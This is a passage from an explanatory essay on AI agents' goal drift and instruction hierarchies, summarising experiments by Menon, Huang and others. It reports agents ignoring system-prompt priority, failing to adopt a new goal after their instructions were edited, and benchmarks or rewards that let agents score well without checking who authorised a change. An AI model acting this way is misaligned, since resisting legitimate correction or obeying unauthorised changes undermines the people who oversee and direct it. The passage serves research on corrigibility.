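A common arrangement is an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages. Menon and colleagues tested whether agents follow it by giving them a system prompt that called for maximum profit, then a user message that told them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Following the hierarchy did not reliably predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the two GPT models in this test, yet it readily inherited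 drift.

A fixed ranking is also too simple for many tasks. A hotel guest can change the dates of a stay but can't authorise a refund that the hotel's rules forbid, so an agent needs to know which requirements each person controls. Huang and colleagues specify who may authorise an update in each scenario, but every update in their benchmark is legitimate, so an agent that accepted changes from anyone would not score any worse. In the tests of direct pressure, by contrast, an agent could get a perfect score by never accepting a change.

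Training data can have the same flaw. Suppose an agent sees 100 requests for a change, 70 of them from someone with the authority to make it. Accepting every request is right 70% of the time, and refusing every request 30%. To do better, the agent has to use the source of the request. But if all 100 are legitimate, accepting everything earns full reward and the agent doesn't learn to check the source, much as the robot at the two tables had no need to read its instruction. Yardımcı's proposal for robots, which rewards fulfilling the current instruction, would have this problem if every new instruction in training came from the rightful user. Training only on pressure that the agent should resist would teach it to ignore legitimate revisions as well.

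Another of Menon and colleagues' experiments suggests that an agent can resist pressure to abandon its goal but still fail to adopt a new one when its instructions change. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers edited the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had both resisted 30 rounds of pressure, consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually adopted it. GPT-5.1 usually did too, and it had also resisted pressure, so one model can do both. The agents that failed may not have detected the change, because no message announced it and their context was full of their own earlier decisions in favour of profit.

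Sticking to a goal is desirable only if the goal is right or someone can still correct it. In the emergency-room simulation, the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, so an agent that began to prioritise the sickest patients counted as drifting. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift more strongly may also be less *corrigible*, meaning less open to correction by the people responsible for them.
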